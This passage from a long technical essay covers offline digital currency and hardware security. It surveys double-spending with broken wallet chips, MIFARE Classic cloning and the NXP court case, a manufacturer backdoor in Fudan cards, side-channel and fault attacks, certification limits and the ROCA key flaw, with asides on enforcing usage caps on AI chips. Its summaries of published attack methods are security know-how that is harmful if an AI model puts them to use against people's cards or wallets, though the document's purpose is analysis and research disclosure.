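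The limit still works in Ben's chip, which refuses any payment that would take him above €500, so each honest wallet can accept only so much at one time. If Ana can reach m wallets, and their owners empty each one r times before the issuer reacts, she can pass on up to m × r × €500. Ten accomplices who each redeem one full wallet already get €5,000, ten times the most that Ana's wallet should ever hold. The issuer can slow this down by limiting how much each account may redeem, since redemption happens online.

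In general, a rule survives a broken chip only if someone other than Ana can check it. Jager suggests several further rules, including money that expires and a cap on how many times people can pass it on offline. They differ a good deal in this respect:

| Safeguard | Who can enforce it if Ana's chip is broken | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding limit | Each payee's chip, for the payee's own balance | Pay many people |
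| Limit per payment | The payee's chip | Make many small payments |
| Limit on total spending before reconnection | Nobody offline, if only her chip keeps the total | Ignore the limit |
| Expiring wallet certificate | The payee's device, if it knows the date | Cheat until the certificate expires |
| Expiring tokens | The payee's device and the issuer | Copy a token until it expires |
| Cap on the number of transfers | The payee's chip, if the money carries a record of them | Spend many copies herself |
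| Revocation list | The payee's device, once it has the list | Pay people who don't have the list yet |

Forced reconnection is therefore much stronger if the wallet's certificate also expires, because Ben's device can then refuse Ana's payment without relying on her chip's count. But expiry also affects honest users. Jager warns that expiring money may conflict with using a currency as a long-term store of value, and a wallet that has to reconnect regularly is less useful in a long power cut.

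### How fast a revocation spreads

Once the issuer has identified Ana's wallet, it can revoke the wallet's certificate. Ben's phone can't refuse her payment until it receives word of the revocation, and Ben may be offline too. Briolette, an open-source test system for offline money, therefore lets wallets pass this information to each other. Before making a payment, two wallets share the latest signed update that either has received.

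*An Assessment Framework to Offline Functionality in Central Bank Digital Currencies*, by Nekriach, Michalopoulos and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the Bank of Canada, uses Briolette to model how well this works. It simulates up to 50,000 users who move among 64 places and pay one another and 30 merchants. Some layouts imitate a city, with a few busy hubs, and others a rural area. Users can make six offline payments before they have to connect, and merchants reconcile every eight steps of a 72-step run. In the main experiments, between one in eleven and one in two users try to double-spend.

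In each step, a user also has a 1% chance of contacting the bank online. At that rate alone, about half of the users would never contact the bank during the 72-step run (0.99⁷² is about 0.49). Many users therefore have to learn about revoked wallets from merchants and other users, and people who rarely meet anyone will be the last to find out.

The model estimates what share of counterfeits and double-spenders the system catches, not how much money a central bank would lose. It also assumes a very large share of ordinary cheats, whereas designers worry most that an attack might begin with one laboratory and one broken chip that issues money at high speed. Detection software can also have flaws. Nekriach and colleagues had to improve Briolette's method for finding double-spending because the original ignored some cases.

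Revocation is hardest after a class break. If anyone with the right tools can break one popular model of phone, the issuer can either revoke each dishonest wallet as it appears or revoke the whole model and cut off its honest users. Jager considers spreading wallets over different chip designs so that one flaw affects fewer people. But he adds that each extra design can have its own flaws and needs its own updates, and that a few manufacturers make most of the devices anyway.

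### Golemanov's case for money with a history

Revocation also requires the issuer to know which wallet is broken. In *The offline digital euro*, a commentary for the central-banking think tank OMFIF, Golemanov (2026) assumes that a chip will eventually be compromised and argues that the planned offline euro would not give the issuer this information. An ECB presentation of April 2026 describes a secure element that debits and credits a balance. A balance does not record where money came from, so false money cannot be distinguished from genuine money after the first payment.

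The issuer keeps a total of the offline money in circulation, so it would eventually notice that people are redeeming more than it issued. In his account, the issuer can tell from this total that somebody created money, but not who did it or which wallets now hold it. It may also find out late, because if people legitimately hold €1 billion offline, a few million false euros can be redeemed as if they were part of that billion. The issuer can be certain of fraud only when redemptions exceed everything it has issued, although unusual patterns might alert it earlier.

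This check works only because money has to go back to the issuer, or at least be accepted by someone. A usage cap on an AI chip has no equivalent step, because an owner who gets around the cap has the results of the computation and never needs to present them to anyone.

Golemanov would replace the balance with tokens of fixed value, each with its own identifier and a signed record of its transfers. The central bank would store one line per token, marking the furthest point it has seen in that token's history. If Ana gives the same token to both Ben and Dario, the bank will eventually receive two transfer records that conflict from the same point onward, both signed by her device.

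A broken chip can copy units but not forge them, so every false unit shares its identifier with a genuine one. But neither Ben nor Dario can spot a copy during a payment, so the proposal helps the issuer contain the damage rather than prevent it.

One drawback of keeping a transfer history is the storage it takes up. Suppose each transfer adds 100 bytes, roughly enough for a signature and the recipient's public key. After 100 transfers, a unit carries 10 kilobytes of history. To accept fifty such units, the payee's device has to receive 500 kilobytes and check 5,000 signatures. Partly for this reason, Michalopoulos and colleagues chose a balance instead of units. A payment with their prototype takes less than five seconds, however many times the money has changed hands. Designers who use units can shorten the record by having the bank exchange an old unit for a new one, as Briolette does.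 *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by Hayes that also lets the bank refresh long chains of signatures. But the user has to go online for every exchange.

The more serious drawback is the loss of privacy. In the simplest version, each payee receives a list of the devices that held the unit before, and the central bank sees the list when the unit comes back. The French and German data protection authorities support an offline mode because it would leave no payment history at any central point, according to *Digital Euro*, an article on the German news site heise. A new public key for each payment would hide the users, but Androulaki and colleagues point out that it would also make double-spenders difficult or impossible to identify. As a compromise, they encrypt identities, which requires an honest auditor and more computing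 than a secure element can do. *Offline Digital Euro* (2024), which assumes that attackers can breach secure hardware, has a similar trade-off, because finding the right person among many holders requires each token to include details of every transaction.

A transfer record also identifies a device, whose owner may not be the guilty person. If someone clones Ben's wallet and double-spends with the copy, the signatures point to Ben. Jager calls a system non-frameable if nobody, including the bank, can make an honest user look like a double-spender. Cryptography can guarantee this only while Ben's key stays secret, and here the hardware failure has exposed it.

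The issuer also needs a rule for who bears the loss. If chips store balances, it has to honour both false and genuine money or refuse both. If they store Golemanov's units, it could refuse the second copy of a unit, but an honest payee would then lose the money. *Digital Euro*, a research paper in FAQ form, notes that the ECB leaves open who is liable in such cases. Payees would have good reason to find out before accepting offline payments from strangers.

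### Whether digital cash should rely on trusted hardware

In *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money*, Goodell (2026) would avoid these problems by not offering fully offline payments. He argues that the essential feature of cash is that people hold it directly, without an account or a custodian. People can hold digital money this way even if the payer or the recipient has to be online for each payment. A service provider can then check for double-spending, so nobody needs a chip that enforces limits on its owner.

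He points out that almost all non-cash retail payments already use a network at some stage. When a customer pays by card in a shop, only the terminal has to be online. One of his examples, GNU Taler, works similarly. Users store anonymous coins on their own devices, and the issuer checks each coin against a list of those already redeemed. In another design he favours, the coin carries its own history and a ledger stores only combined entries for each period, with no record of individual coins or their owners.

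Goodell also objects to certified hardware for reasons unrelated to fraud. If a public currency requires it, people must hold their money in devices that other parties control, and usually need a smartphone. He adds that trusted hardware has well-established vulnerabilities, so users would give up control for protection that may fail.

Goodell's approach deals with a broken chip more thoroughly than any of the limits in the table, since a payer who fully controls her device still can't spend a coin that the issuer has already redeemed. But Ana could not pay Ben with it in the mountain hut, and nobody could pay during a network failure, which is one of the main reasons central banks want an offline version. Goodell partly answers that cash already works in those situations. That is reasonable where people still carry cash and shops accept it, but he notes that both are becoming less common.

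Jager gives the main reply in favour of hardware. He agrees with much of the criticism. He cites a long series of successful attacks, writes that certification can't rule out future ones, and concludes that double-spending is clearly possible even with secure hardware. He still thinks an anonymous offline euro is feasible if designers combine several defences. Ideally, the money should stay safe unless both the hardware and the cryptography are broken. His other defences include the limits described above, transaction logs for later audits, and delayed finality, which makes offline payments provisional until the wallets reconnect.

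Layered defences are convincing only if the layers fail separately, and several of these don't. Breaking Ana's chip, for example, also breaks the spending total it keeps. The other defences have to fit the currency that the central bank wants to offer. The ECB has promised that payments will be final, that people can spend the money they receive at once, and that privacy will be similar to cash. Immediate finality rules out provisional payments, and cash-like privacy leaves little room for logs or transfer records. Of the defences Jager lists, this leaves mainly limits on amounts, which slow the fraud down, and revocation, which is possible only once there is a suspect. The design as the ECB has described it also falls short of his ideal that either layer should be enough, because a broken chip can put valid signatures on false payments.

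## Cloned transit cards

Public transport operators have dealt with dishonest cardholders for years. Many transit cards store a balance, and a passenger who can change it can travel free. The best-documented case is the MIFARE Classic, a contactless card that researchers broke in 2007 and 2008. At the time, Londoners were using it every day and the Netherlands was introducing it nationwide.

### Why the balance is on the card

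Mastercard's *Transport for London case study* (2017) gives the limit for a transaction at a London card reader as 500 milliseconds, about the time it takes to walk through a gate without slowing down. Card readers on moving buses also may not have a reliable connection. A system that had to check every passenger with a central computer would have been slow at best, and sometimes it would have received no answer.

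London's Oyster card, launched in 2003, stores the passenger's season ticket or balance on the card itself, as MayorWatch's *Much delayed but TfL's contactless rail fares can't fail to impress* explains. At each tap, the reader determines the type of journey, checks for a season ticket, calculates the fare, applies any daily cap and debits the card.

The card checks that the reader has a secret key before it opens the relevant part of its memory. The gate checks that the card has the same key, that the ticket or balance is sufficient, and that the operator hasn't blocked the card. The back office checks the transaction records for contradictions, such as a card that had £12 on it last night and has £20 this morning without a top-up, but it gets those records only after the gate has let the passenger through.

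The MIFARE Classic is also a much simpler device than the secure elements in offline wallets. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008) describes it as essentially a memory chip with secure communication added. It runs no payment program that could require a debit before a payment. A card reader with the right key can write a new balance, so the balance's security depends almost entirely on keeping the keys secret.

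### Two ways to recover a secret cipher

NXP, a chip maker formerly part of Philips, sold the MIFARE Classic with its own encryption method, CRYPTO1, and kept the design secret. Garcia and colleagues, citing NXP, report sales of more than a billion cards for the whole MIFARE family, with about 200 million Classic cards in use, while Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, attribute over a billion sales to the Classic alone. By either count, it was the most widely used card of its kind.

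Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz presented the first partial results in Berlin in December 2007. Their team had photographed the layers of the chip through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip contains several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types of gate, so software could find most of the gates once the researchers had identified an example of each type. They knew that the cipher had to include a 48-bit register, so they could narrow their search to one corner instead of working out the whole chip. Recordings of the data exchanged between a card and a reader supplied the details missing from the photographs.

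Garcia's group at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked from the radio traffic instead. They built a device for about €40 that could listen to cards and imitate them, and they studied how genuine readers responded to it. An online description of a related NXP cipher helped them guess the structure of this one. The Berlin talk had encouraged them but left out important parts of the cipher, which they recovered without opening a chip.

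Once the cipher was known, attacks quickly became faster. The early ones needed a genuine reader, such as a ticket gate. *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity* (Courtois, 2009) then showed that access to the card alone was enough, so someone sitting next to a passenger on a train could copy her card. Other researchers found the same weakness independently.

| Attack | Access and equipment | Published time |
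|---|---|---|
| Nohl and colleagues, trying every key | Two recorded exchanges and 64 programmable chips | Under 50 minutes |
| Nohl and colleagues, using prepared tables | A genuine reader and a few terabytes of storage | Seconds to minutes |
| Garcia and colleagues, first attack | A genuine reader and a one-terabyte table that takes an afternoon to compute | 2 to 14 minutes to collect the data |
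| Garcia and colleagues, second attack | One or two exchanges with a genuine reader and an ordinary computer | Under a second |
| Courtois | A few minutes close to the card, with no reader | Minutes at first, later about 10 seconds |

All of these attacks reveal secret keys. An attacker who has the keys and the contents of a card's memory can make a copy of the card that a gate accepts.

### What was wrong with the design

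The 48-bit key was too short. It has 2⁴⁸ possible values, or about 281 trillion, and Nohl and colleagues tried them all in 50 minutes, at more than 90 billion a second, with equipment that a moderately funded attacker could buy. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would have taken the same equipment 2¹⁶ times as long, or about six years. Nohl and colleagues estimated that a 64-bit cipher with better random numbers would have fitted into the same area of silicon.

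The MIFARE Classic's random numbers, which should have kept attackers from reusing old recordings or preparing answers in advance, were also poor. The generator had only 65,535 possible outputs and started from the same point whenever the card powered up, so its output depended only on how long the card had been on. An attacker who controlled the timing could get the same number repeatedly. The card also combined its key with its identity number so simply that a table of keys prepared for one card worked for all of them.

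Some of the weakness came from how operators used the card. Nohl and colleagues write that cards in one system may share the key for reading data, so that operators don't have to distribute many keys to offline readers. Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) singles out the serious risk in systems where all cards and readers share one key, as in some office buildings.

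Secrecy lasted 14 years and made these faults harder for customers to see, but it may not have stopped everyone with a commercial reason to look. Teuwen (2024) notes in *MIFARE Classic* that a 2001 patent application by the Chinese chip maker Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics appears to describe the CRYPTO1 protocol, seven years before academics published it. Both the Nohl and Radboud teams cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key.

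Nohl and colleagues found no tamper-proofing or deliberate obfuscation when they took the MIFARE Classic chip apart, so this was not a failure of tamper resistance in the usual sense. They add that tamper-proofing would have done little to stop them, because it can protect stored keys but leaves the structure of the circuits intact. Cloning a card afterwards didn't require opening it. The MIFARE Classic is therefore weak evidence about how well a carefully built secure element can withstand laboratory attacks, but better evidence that tamper resistance wouldn't have secured a badly designed protocol.

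Cost explains part of the design. The cipher took up the equivalent of about 400 simple logic gates, while the smallest known version of AES, the standard public cipher, needed 3,400. The card sold for about €0.50, and cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. Speed is a weaker justification, because AES on such a card took about 10 milliseconds per operation, a small part of the half second available at a fare gate.

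### A day of free travel in London

Garcia and colleagues tested their attacks on real Oyster cards and the Dutch OV-chipkaart, and found that they could clone a card or restore it to an earlier state. Restoring a card is the same rollback that threatens offline wallets, and it would let Ana spend one £20 balance on fares repeatedly.

The chip had counters that can only go down, which the transit systems weren't using, and Garcia and colleagues suggested that these might help. Such a counter would stop Ana from restoring a genuine card to an earlier state, much like the monotonic counter in a wallet, but it wouldn't protect against a device that imitates the card, since a device with the right keys can report any counter value its owner chooses.

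In 2008 some of the Radboud researchers cloned an Oyster card, travelled on the London Underground for a day and then restored the balance, according to press reports cited by Finextra. They also made gates jam shut, according to iTnews' *Researchers crack London tube card security*.

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the system, replied that breaking the card was not the same as breaking Oyster. It said it checked the system every 24 hours, so a criminal could get at most a day's free travel. In American Banker's *Oyster System Still Secure, Agency Contends*, Oyster development manager Peter Lewis says that TfL can spot cloned cards immediately, but declines to explain how. In the same article, TfL's director of fares, Shashi Verma, says he knows of no cloned Oyster cards, although the researchers had reportedly travelled on one the month before.

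The one-day limit holds only if the daily check catches every copy. Finextra reported that TfL promised to stop fraudulent cards within 24 hours of discovering them, which is a weaker promise because discovery could take any length of time. Garcia and colleagues wrote that someone should examine whether the back-office systems were adequate.

Still, the economics favored TfL. In *Hacking Mifare Transport Cards*, Schneier (2008) thought that cloning was feasible for a technically skilled person but too complicated for the average fare dodger, and that the police would probably soon catch anyone selling cloned cards on a large scale. He also pointed out that blocking a card can hurt its owner more than the thief, for example if the thief copied Ana's card by brushing past her. If Ana has tampered with her own card, she loses a cheap piece of plastic and has to start again with another one.

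In these accounts, TfL gave assurances but no published estimate of its losses. In 2013, its *TfL teams up with policing partners* quoted Verma as saying that fraudulent use of Oyster, which includes more than cloning, was not a frequent problem. Such statements are some evidence that containment worked, but they don't establish how much money cloning cost, and an operator that wants to keep passengers' trust has little reason to disclose its losses.

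The power to switch cards off has its own risks, as two faults in London showed that same summer. SecureIDNews' *Thousands of Oyster cards rendered inoperable* (2008) reports that a fault in July disabled between 40,000 and 60,000 cards. It took about four hours to correct, and Transport for London (TfL) had to issue new cards to the affected passengers. A second fault soon afterwards took readers at Underground stations offline. TfL's *Oyster cards* attributes both faults to incorrect data tables sent out by the contractor that ran the system. Although no attacker was involved, these errors disrupted ordinary passengers far more than the researchers' cloned card did.

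### The Dutch card and NXP's court case

The Netherlands was still introducing the OV-chipkaart at the time of the discovery. Some of its cards used the MIFARE Classic, and others used the MIFARE Ultralight, a simpler chip without encryption that a Radboud student had already cloned. iTnews reports that Wouter Teepe, one of the Radboud researchers, presented evidence to the Dutch parliament, which had already delayed the €1 billion system.

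The Radboud group had found the main weakness in March 2008. The university says in a statement on the case (Radboud University Nijmegen, 2008) that it told the government and NXP at once and in confidence. It then held back the details and sent NXP the finished article in June, with publication planned for October. Early in July, NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, the university had offered to let an arbitrator set the publication date, but NXP did not accept.

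EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) reports NXP's argument that the article would make it easy for criminals to break into buildings and travel for free. On 18 July the judge ruled against the company. The university's account of the ruling stresses freedom of expression and the public's interest in knowing about a product's faults, and says the judge found that the researchers had acted with due care. The Next Web's *Free public transport in Hong Kong, Britain and The Netherlands* (2008) quotes the court as saying any damage to NXP came from making and selling the chip, not from the article.

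NXP had some reason to complain about the timing. DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reports that NXP director Fred Rausch said the company had wanted time to take further security measures before anyone could clone the chip on a large scale. Seven months is long enough to improve fraud checks but far too short to replace millions of cards and their readers. But a ban would have restrained only the Radboud group. Nohl's team had already worked out the cipher from the silicon, and Courtois and others soon found better attacks. Schneier welcomed the ruling because it encouraged companies to build proper security instead of threatening researchers.

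### Replacing millions of cards

TfL decided to move Oyster to the MIFARE DESFire, a more expensive NXP card. NFC Times' *Transport for London to Discard Mifare Classic* reports that TfL planned to start with more than a million Freedom Passes, the discount cards for pensioners, which it was about to replace anyway. DESFire cards support established public ciphers, though researchers later extracted keys from an early version through a side channel.

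About six million Oyster cards were in regular use around that time, and they accounted for some 80 per cent of payments on Transport for London's network, according to Electronic Payments International. TfL's *ICT14483 Framework for Oystercard Supply* (2025) dates the introduction of DESFire to 2010. It also gives TfL's expected spending as £6 million to £9 million a year for 6.5 to 8.5 million cards, or about £1 each.

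Even at that price, the old cards stayed in use. *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (2015) lists London, Boston, Taiwan and the Netherlands among places whose transport systems used the Classic. TfL had been issuing DESFire cards for five years by then, so the remaining Classic cards in London were presumably older ones that people had kept. Teuwen attributes the card's popularity, which continued into 2024, to inertia and the cost of changing whole systems. The cards are only part of that cost, because readers and software have to change too.

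Manufacturers tried to repair the Classic without replacing it. Newer versions generated better random numbers and fixed other mistakes, but the 2015 paper showed how to recover keys from these hardened cards too, if the attacker already knew one key. Some of the weaknesses are in the protocol itself. Teuwen explains that a card can't correct them and still work with existing readers, so every "compatible" card has them.

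### A hidden key in compatible cards

In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released the FM11RF08S, an unlicensed substitute for the MIFARE Classic card with new protection against attacks that use only the card. Teuwen, of the French security company Quarkslab, examined it with the Proxmark3, a widely available tool for testing contactless cards. He found an undocumented command protected by a secret key. He recovered the key, which was the same in every FM11RF08S.

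Anyone who knows that key and has the card for a few minutes can recover all the keys that the operator has set. This works even if a hotel or transport company has followed the usual advice to use separate keys for every card, because the manufacturer's hidden key opens all of them.

Quarkslab's *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* (2024) reports that the previous Fudan model had a similar backdoor with a different key. That key also worked on some old cards from NXP itself and from the German chip maker Infineon. Quarkslab found Fudan's cards in many hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and suspects that many buyers don't know whose chips they have.

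Quarkslab calls the hidden command a backdoor. A common key might come from a deliberate plan to read customers' cards or from a test function carelessly left in, but the difference matters little to a customer whose keys are exposed. Courtois had warned in 2009 that a single smartcard developer could compromise the security of governments and businesses, intentionally or not. Quarkslab advised customers to find out which chips they had and assess the risk. It recommended more robust cards but said it could not guarantee that those had no backdoors.

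Under the AI proposals, owners would have to trust that the manufacturer had not left itself a way into their chips, and regulators that no hidden command lets an owner switch off the limits. Fudan's command went publicly unnoticed for years in a cheap chip with a few simple functions, and an AI chip is far more complicated.

### Sony's older FeliCa chips

FeliCa, Sony's contactless technology, had a better reputation. Sony (2020) reported shipping more than 1.4 billion chips in total, in cards and phones used for transport, payment and access control. On 28 August 2025, after a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, Sony confirmed in *Regarding Vulnerability Report on Some Models of FeliCa IC Chips* (2025) that attackers could potentially read and change data on some models shipped before 2017.

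Yudai Kirishiki of the company Unknown Technologies had found the flaw and reported it through Japan's official system for handling vulnerabilities. The transport blog Ata Distance, in *Kyodo exclusive report claims some FeliCa chips are vulnerable* (2025), accused Kyodo of breaking that system's disclosure rules for a scoop based on very little information.

In July 2026, JVN published the official Japanese advisory, *Vulnerability in certain IC chips of contactless IC card "FeliCa"* (2026), which describes the fault as a missing cryptographic step. It rates the severity at 7.0 out of 10 and the attack complexity as low, but lists physical access to the card as a requirement. It does not give the time or equipment needed for the attack, or the number of chips with the fault.

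Tampering with a card requires physical access, which hinders a thief but not the card's owner. When the balance is stored on the card, the risk depends on whether the operator would notice a change, so Sony stresses that security depends on each service's overall system as well as on the chip. So far, Sony has responded by giving service providers guidance on countermeasures, and it has not announced a general recall. Citing information from the providers, it tells users that they can continue to use the services.

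### Taking the balance off the card

A more thorough answer to cloning is to stop storing the balance on the card. In account-based ticketing, the card only identifies an account, and a central system calculates the fare later. In *Developing a Contactless Bankcard Fare Engine for Transport for London*, a thesis funded by TfL, Lau (2009) worked out how this could work with ordinary bank cards. The central system has to reconstruct each journey from separate taps, which may arrive late or in the wrong order, and then find the right fare.

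TfL began accepting bank cards on buses in December 2012 and across its network in October 2014, according to *Revolutionising Transit Payments* (Kershaw, 2025), a slide deck by TfL's head of payment operations. By 2025, passengers were making 1.9 million contactless journeys a day on buses and 2.5 million on rail. The reader records the tap, a risk engine and lists of refused cards help decide who may travel, and the back office adds up the day's journeys and charges the account.

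Restoring an old balance achieves nothing in such a system, because the card has no balance to restore. The gate must still accept or reject the card in half a second. Mastercard's *Contactless Brings a More Convenient Commute to London* explains that the new system uses deferred authorisation, which lets the traveller through before the bank has approved the payment. Somebody with a stolen card or an empty account may therefore get a free ride before the system refuses the card. Kershaw lists bad debts, including those from fraud, among TfL's main problems with contactless payment. The operator now risks unpaid fares instead of false balances, but it can limit that risk by updating its lists.

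Transport operators can make this exchange because they control the trains and buses that the passenger is paying to use, so the card doesn't have to enforce anything. With an AI chip, the computing happens inside the owner's hardware. A regulator could track each owner's computing allowance on its own server, but the chip would still have to count accurately and stop when the server sent the command.

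Oyster has been slower to change than the bank cards used alongside it. In January 2026, Transport for London's *TfL awards new seven-year contract to Indra Group* (2026) announced that the new contractor would bring account-based ticketing to the Oyster card, nearly 18 years after the Radboud researchers spent a day travelling on the Underground. It cites more flexible fares and the possibility of putting an Oyster card on a phone as reasons for the change, but doesn't mention cloning.

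## Side-channel and physical attacks on certified chips

The MIFARE Classic failed because of a short key and predictable random numbers, and the makers of bank cards avoid both mistakes. They use published ciphers that have survived decades of analysis, and independent laboratories try to break the chips before they go on sale. Researchers have still extracted keys from such chips, mostly by measuring the chip while it worked, opening it, or finding a mistake in the software the manufacturer supplied with it, rather than through a flaw in the cipher.

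### How a working chip leaks its key

A chip calculates by switching transistors, and each switch draws a little current. The number of transistors switching at a given moment depends partly on the data, so the chip's power use varies slightly with the numbers it is handling. The changing current also produces a weak radio signal that a small antenna nearby can pick up. If a calculation takes longer for some keys than for others, an attacker can time it to narrow down the key. NXP's *Frequently Asked Questions (MF3ICD40)* (2011) compares power analysis to overhearing a conversation by pointing a laser at a window and sensing its vibrations.

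The signal is usually much weaker than the noise around it, but averaging N measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √N. If the signal is a hundredth the size of the noise, a single measurement is useless, but averaging 10,000 reduces the noise to the size of the signal. A thief who has the card for only a few minutes may not have time to take that many measurements, whereas the card's owner can leave the equipment running overnight.

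In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip, for instance through its power supply, its clock signal or a flash of light, to cause an error. The wrong result can reveal something about the key. The error may also make the chip skip a check, which could be worse for an offline wallet. If the chip skips its balance check, the wallet's owner can overspend without learning a key. A chip that checks whether a compute licence is still valid would be vulnerable in the same way.

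Invasive analysis means opening the package and examining or tapping the circuits inside with microscopes and fine probes. It costs more and often ruins several chips, but it can get past defences that only protect against attacks from outside the package.

Designers can weaken the signal, write programs that take the same time for every key, and add noise through random delays and dummy operations. Noise alone gives limited protection, because an attacker can overcome ten times as much noise with a hundred times as many measurements. Masking makes the noise more effective. The chip picks a fresh random number m, splits a secret x into m and x XOR m, and calculates with the two parts separately. (Chaum's coin hides Ana's account number the same way.) Neither part alone reveals anything about x, so the attacker has to combine the leaks from both. The number of measurements needed then grows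 with roughly the fourth power of the noise, so ten times the noise requires about 10,000 times the measurements. Masking also makes the chip slower and larger.

Chips use sensors for unusual voltage, light or temperature to protect against fault attacks, and some also do a calculation twice and compare the results. They use metal shields over the circuits and encryption of internal data transfers to protect against probing.

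### What a certificate covers

Banks and governments can't test all of this themselves, so they rely on certificates. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, licensed laboratories evaluate security products and national authorities certify the results. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design. A separate grade, from AVA_VAN 1 to AVA_VAN 5, describes how capable the attackers are that the product should withstand. The AVA_VAN grade is more informative for a device with a hostile owner.

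The laboratory scores each attack it can devise. It gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the design, equipment and access to the device that the attack requires, including how many samples it uses up. An attack that takes several experts months, with confidential drawings and custom-built machines, scores much higher than an afternoon's work with public documents and cheap instruments. The laboratory scores developing the attack and repeating it on another device separately, then adds the two scores. A smartcard chip earns the top grade if every successful attack on it scores at least 31 points.

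Roche (2024) observes in *EUCLEAK* that secure elements go through the most demanding evaluations that exist and that people often consider them inviolable. Slides by Roche list bank cards and government identity documents among the products AVA_VAN 5 is meant for.

But a top grade means only that the laboratory found no attack scoring below a set threshold, not that nobody can break the chip. The threshold takes no account of what the attacker stands to gain, so one that makes sense for a card with €500 on it may be much too low for a chip that restricts a data centre. The scores for developing an attack and repeating it are also added together, so an attack can reach 31 points mainly because it took a year to develop, even if repeating it takes an hour. This matters when someone owns 10,000 identical chips, because they have to develop the attack only once.

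### From the first warnings to DESFire

In their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn warned against trusting smartcards and other security processors too much. They collected attacks on these chips, some little known outside the chip-testing industry, and concluded that "smartcards are broken routinely". Even a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available turned out to be vulnerable. In a talk on *Tamper Resistance*, Kuhn sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson and Kuhn's *Low cost attacks on tamper resistant devices* put the price of a state-of-the-art semiconductor laboratory at millions of dollars and examined what attackers could do without one. A state or large company that wanted to defeat the limits on its own AI chips could pay for such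 a laboratory.

Power analysis became public in June 1998. Kocher (1998) announced that his team had tested a large number of smartcards and found all of them vulnerable, and that they did not believe any card on the market was immune. *Differential Power Analysis*, by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, set out the method the following year. Customers couldn't escape the problem by changing supplier, because the leak came from the way ordinary circuits calculate. According to Rambus, which later bought their company, the researchers had worked with card makers on it for a year and a half. The researchers considered both better chips and systems that stay secure on hardware that leaks. For example, if a card changes its key often enough, an attacker can't collect enough measurements to recover any one key.

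In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist who ran the chip-analysis firm Flylogic, showed that he had broken into a chip from Infineon's SLE66 family. One version served as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that guards a computer's keys. Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, cites an estimate that as many as 100 million computers and servers had TPMs. Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010) reports that Tarnovsky could read unencrypted code from the chip's internal connections.

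The work took six months, with four spent on practical obstacles and about two on the analysis itself (IOActive, 2011). LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference* puts the microscope's retail price at around $70,000. In Dark Reading's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, Tarnovsky puts microscope time at $350 an hour, so the purchase price would pay for 200 hours. He also went through many chips and needles. In the same article, he says Infineon first told him that what he had done was impossible, then went quiet when he sent a video and the code.

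Tarnovsky believed that similar attacks would work on competitors' chips but had not yet tried them. IOActive later wrote that the techniques applied to every chip of that generation and named products from several makers, though this does not establish that those products had been broken.

The 2011 case involved a chip that had no certificate. The MIFARE DESFire MF3ICD40 was the stronger alternative to the MIFARE Classic and used Triple-DES, an established cipher. In *Breaking Mifare DESFire MF3ICD40*, Oswald and Paar recovered its complete 112-bit key through a side channel without damaging the card. Anyone who has a card's keys can make any number of copies of it. Oswald estimated that the equipment cost a few thousand euros and that the attack took three to seven hours per card.

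NXP's *Update on MIFARE DESFire (MF3ICD40)* (2011) points out that the attack came nine years after the card's introduction and that certified products have to resist this type of attack. The company offered customers help in moving to the certified successor, DESFire EV1. NXP's argument is fair for this card, since laboratories knew about power analysis, tested for it, and would probably have failed the card. The later cases are harder to explain this way because they include chips that had passed laboratory testing.

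### ROCA, a flaw in how certified chips made their keys

An RSA private key starts with two large random primes. The public key contains their product, and the encryption is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from that product. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software library considered only primes of the form k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M), where M is the product of many small primes and only k and a vary. Such primes are quicker to find, but there are far fewer of them.

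Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues discovered in 2017 that this structure made the keys much easier to break. Their attack, which they called ROCA, requires no physical access to the card. According to Ars Technica's *Crippling crypto weakness opens millions of smartcards to cloning* (2017), an attacker can identify an affected key quickly and with little computation from the public key alone, and then calculate the private key. Depending on the product, the attacker can use the private key to impersonate its owner, decrypt messages or forge software signatures, according to SecurityWeek.

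CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) puts the worst case for breaking a 2,048-bit key at 17 days and $40,300 on 1,000 rented computers, and for a 1,024-bit key at 45 minutes and $76. The average is half as much. Black Duck's *What is ROCA?* says the flawed library has been in certified devices since at least 2012. SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017) reports that the affected chips were certified under both the American standard FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, at EAL 5+.

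A flaw in how their chips generated primes left about 750,000 Estonian identity cards vulnerable. Ansper (2017) explained in slides from that November that the flaw could have got through certification because a certificate confirms that certain functions follow their specification, not that a product is secure against every known and unknown threat. When the laboratory evaluated the chip, nobody knew of a weakness in this method of generating primes.

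Repair was easier than for most hardware flaws because the fault was in the keys, not the circuits. The researchers' own page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the vendors that released software updates. *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the affected cards on 3 November and issued new certificates for them. Officials reported no evidence of identity theft.

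### Titan and EUCLEAK

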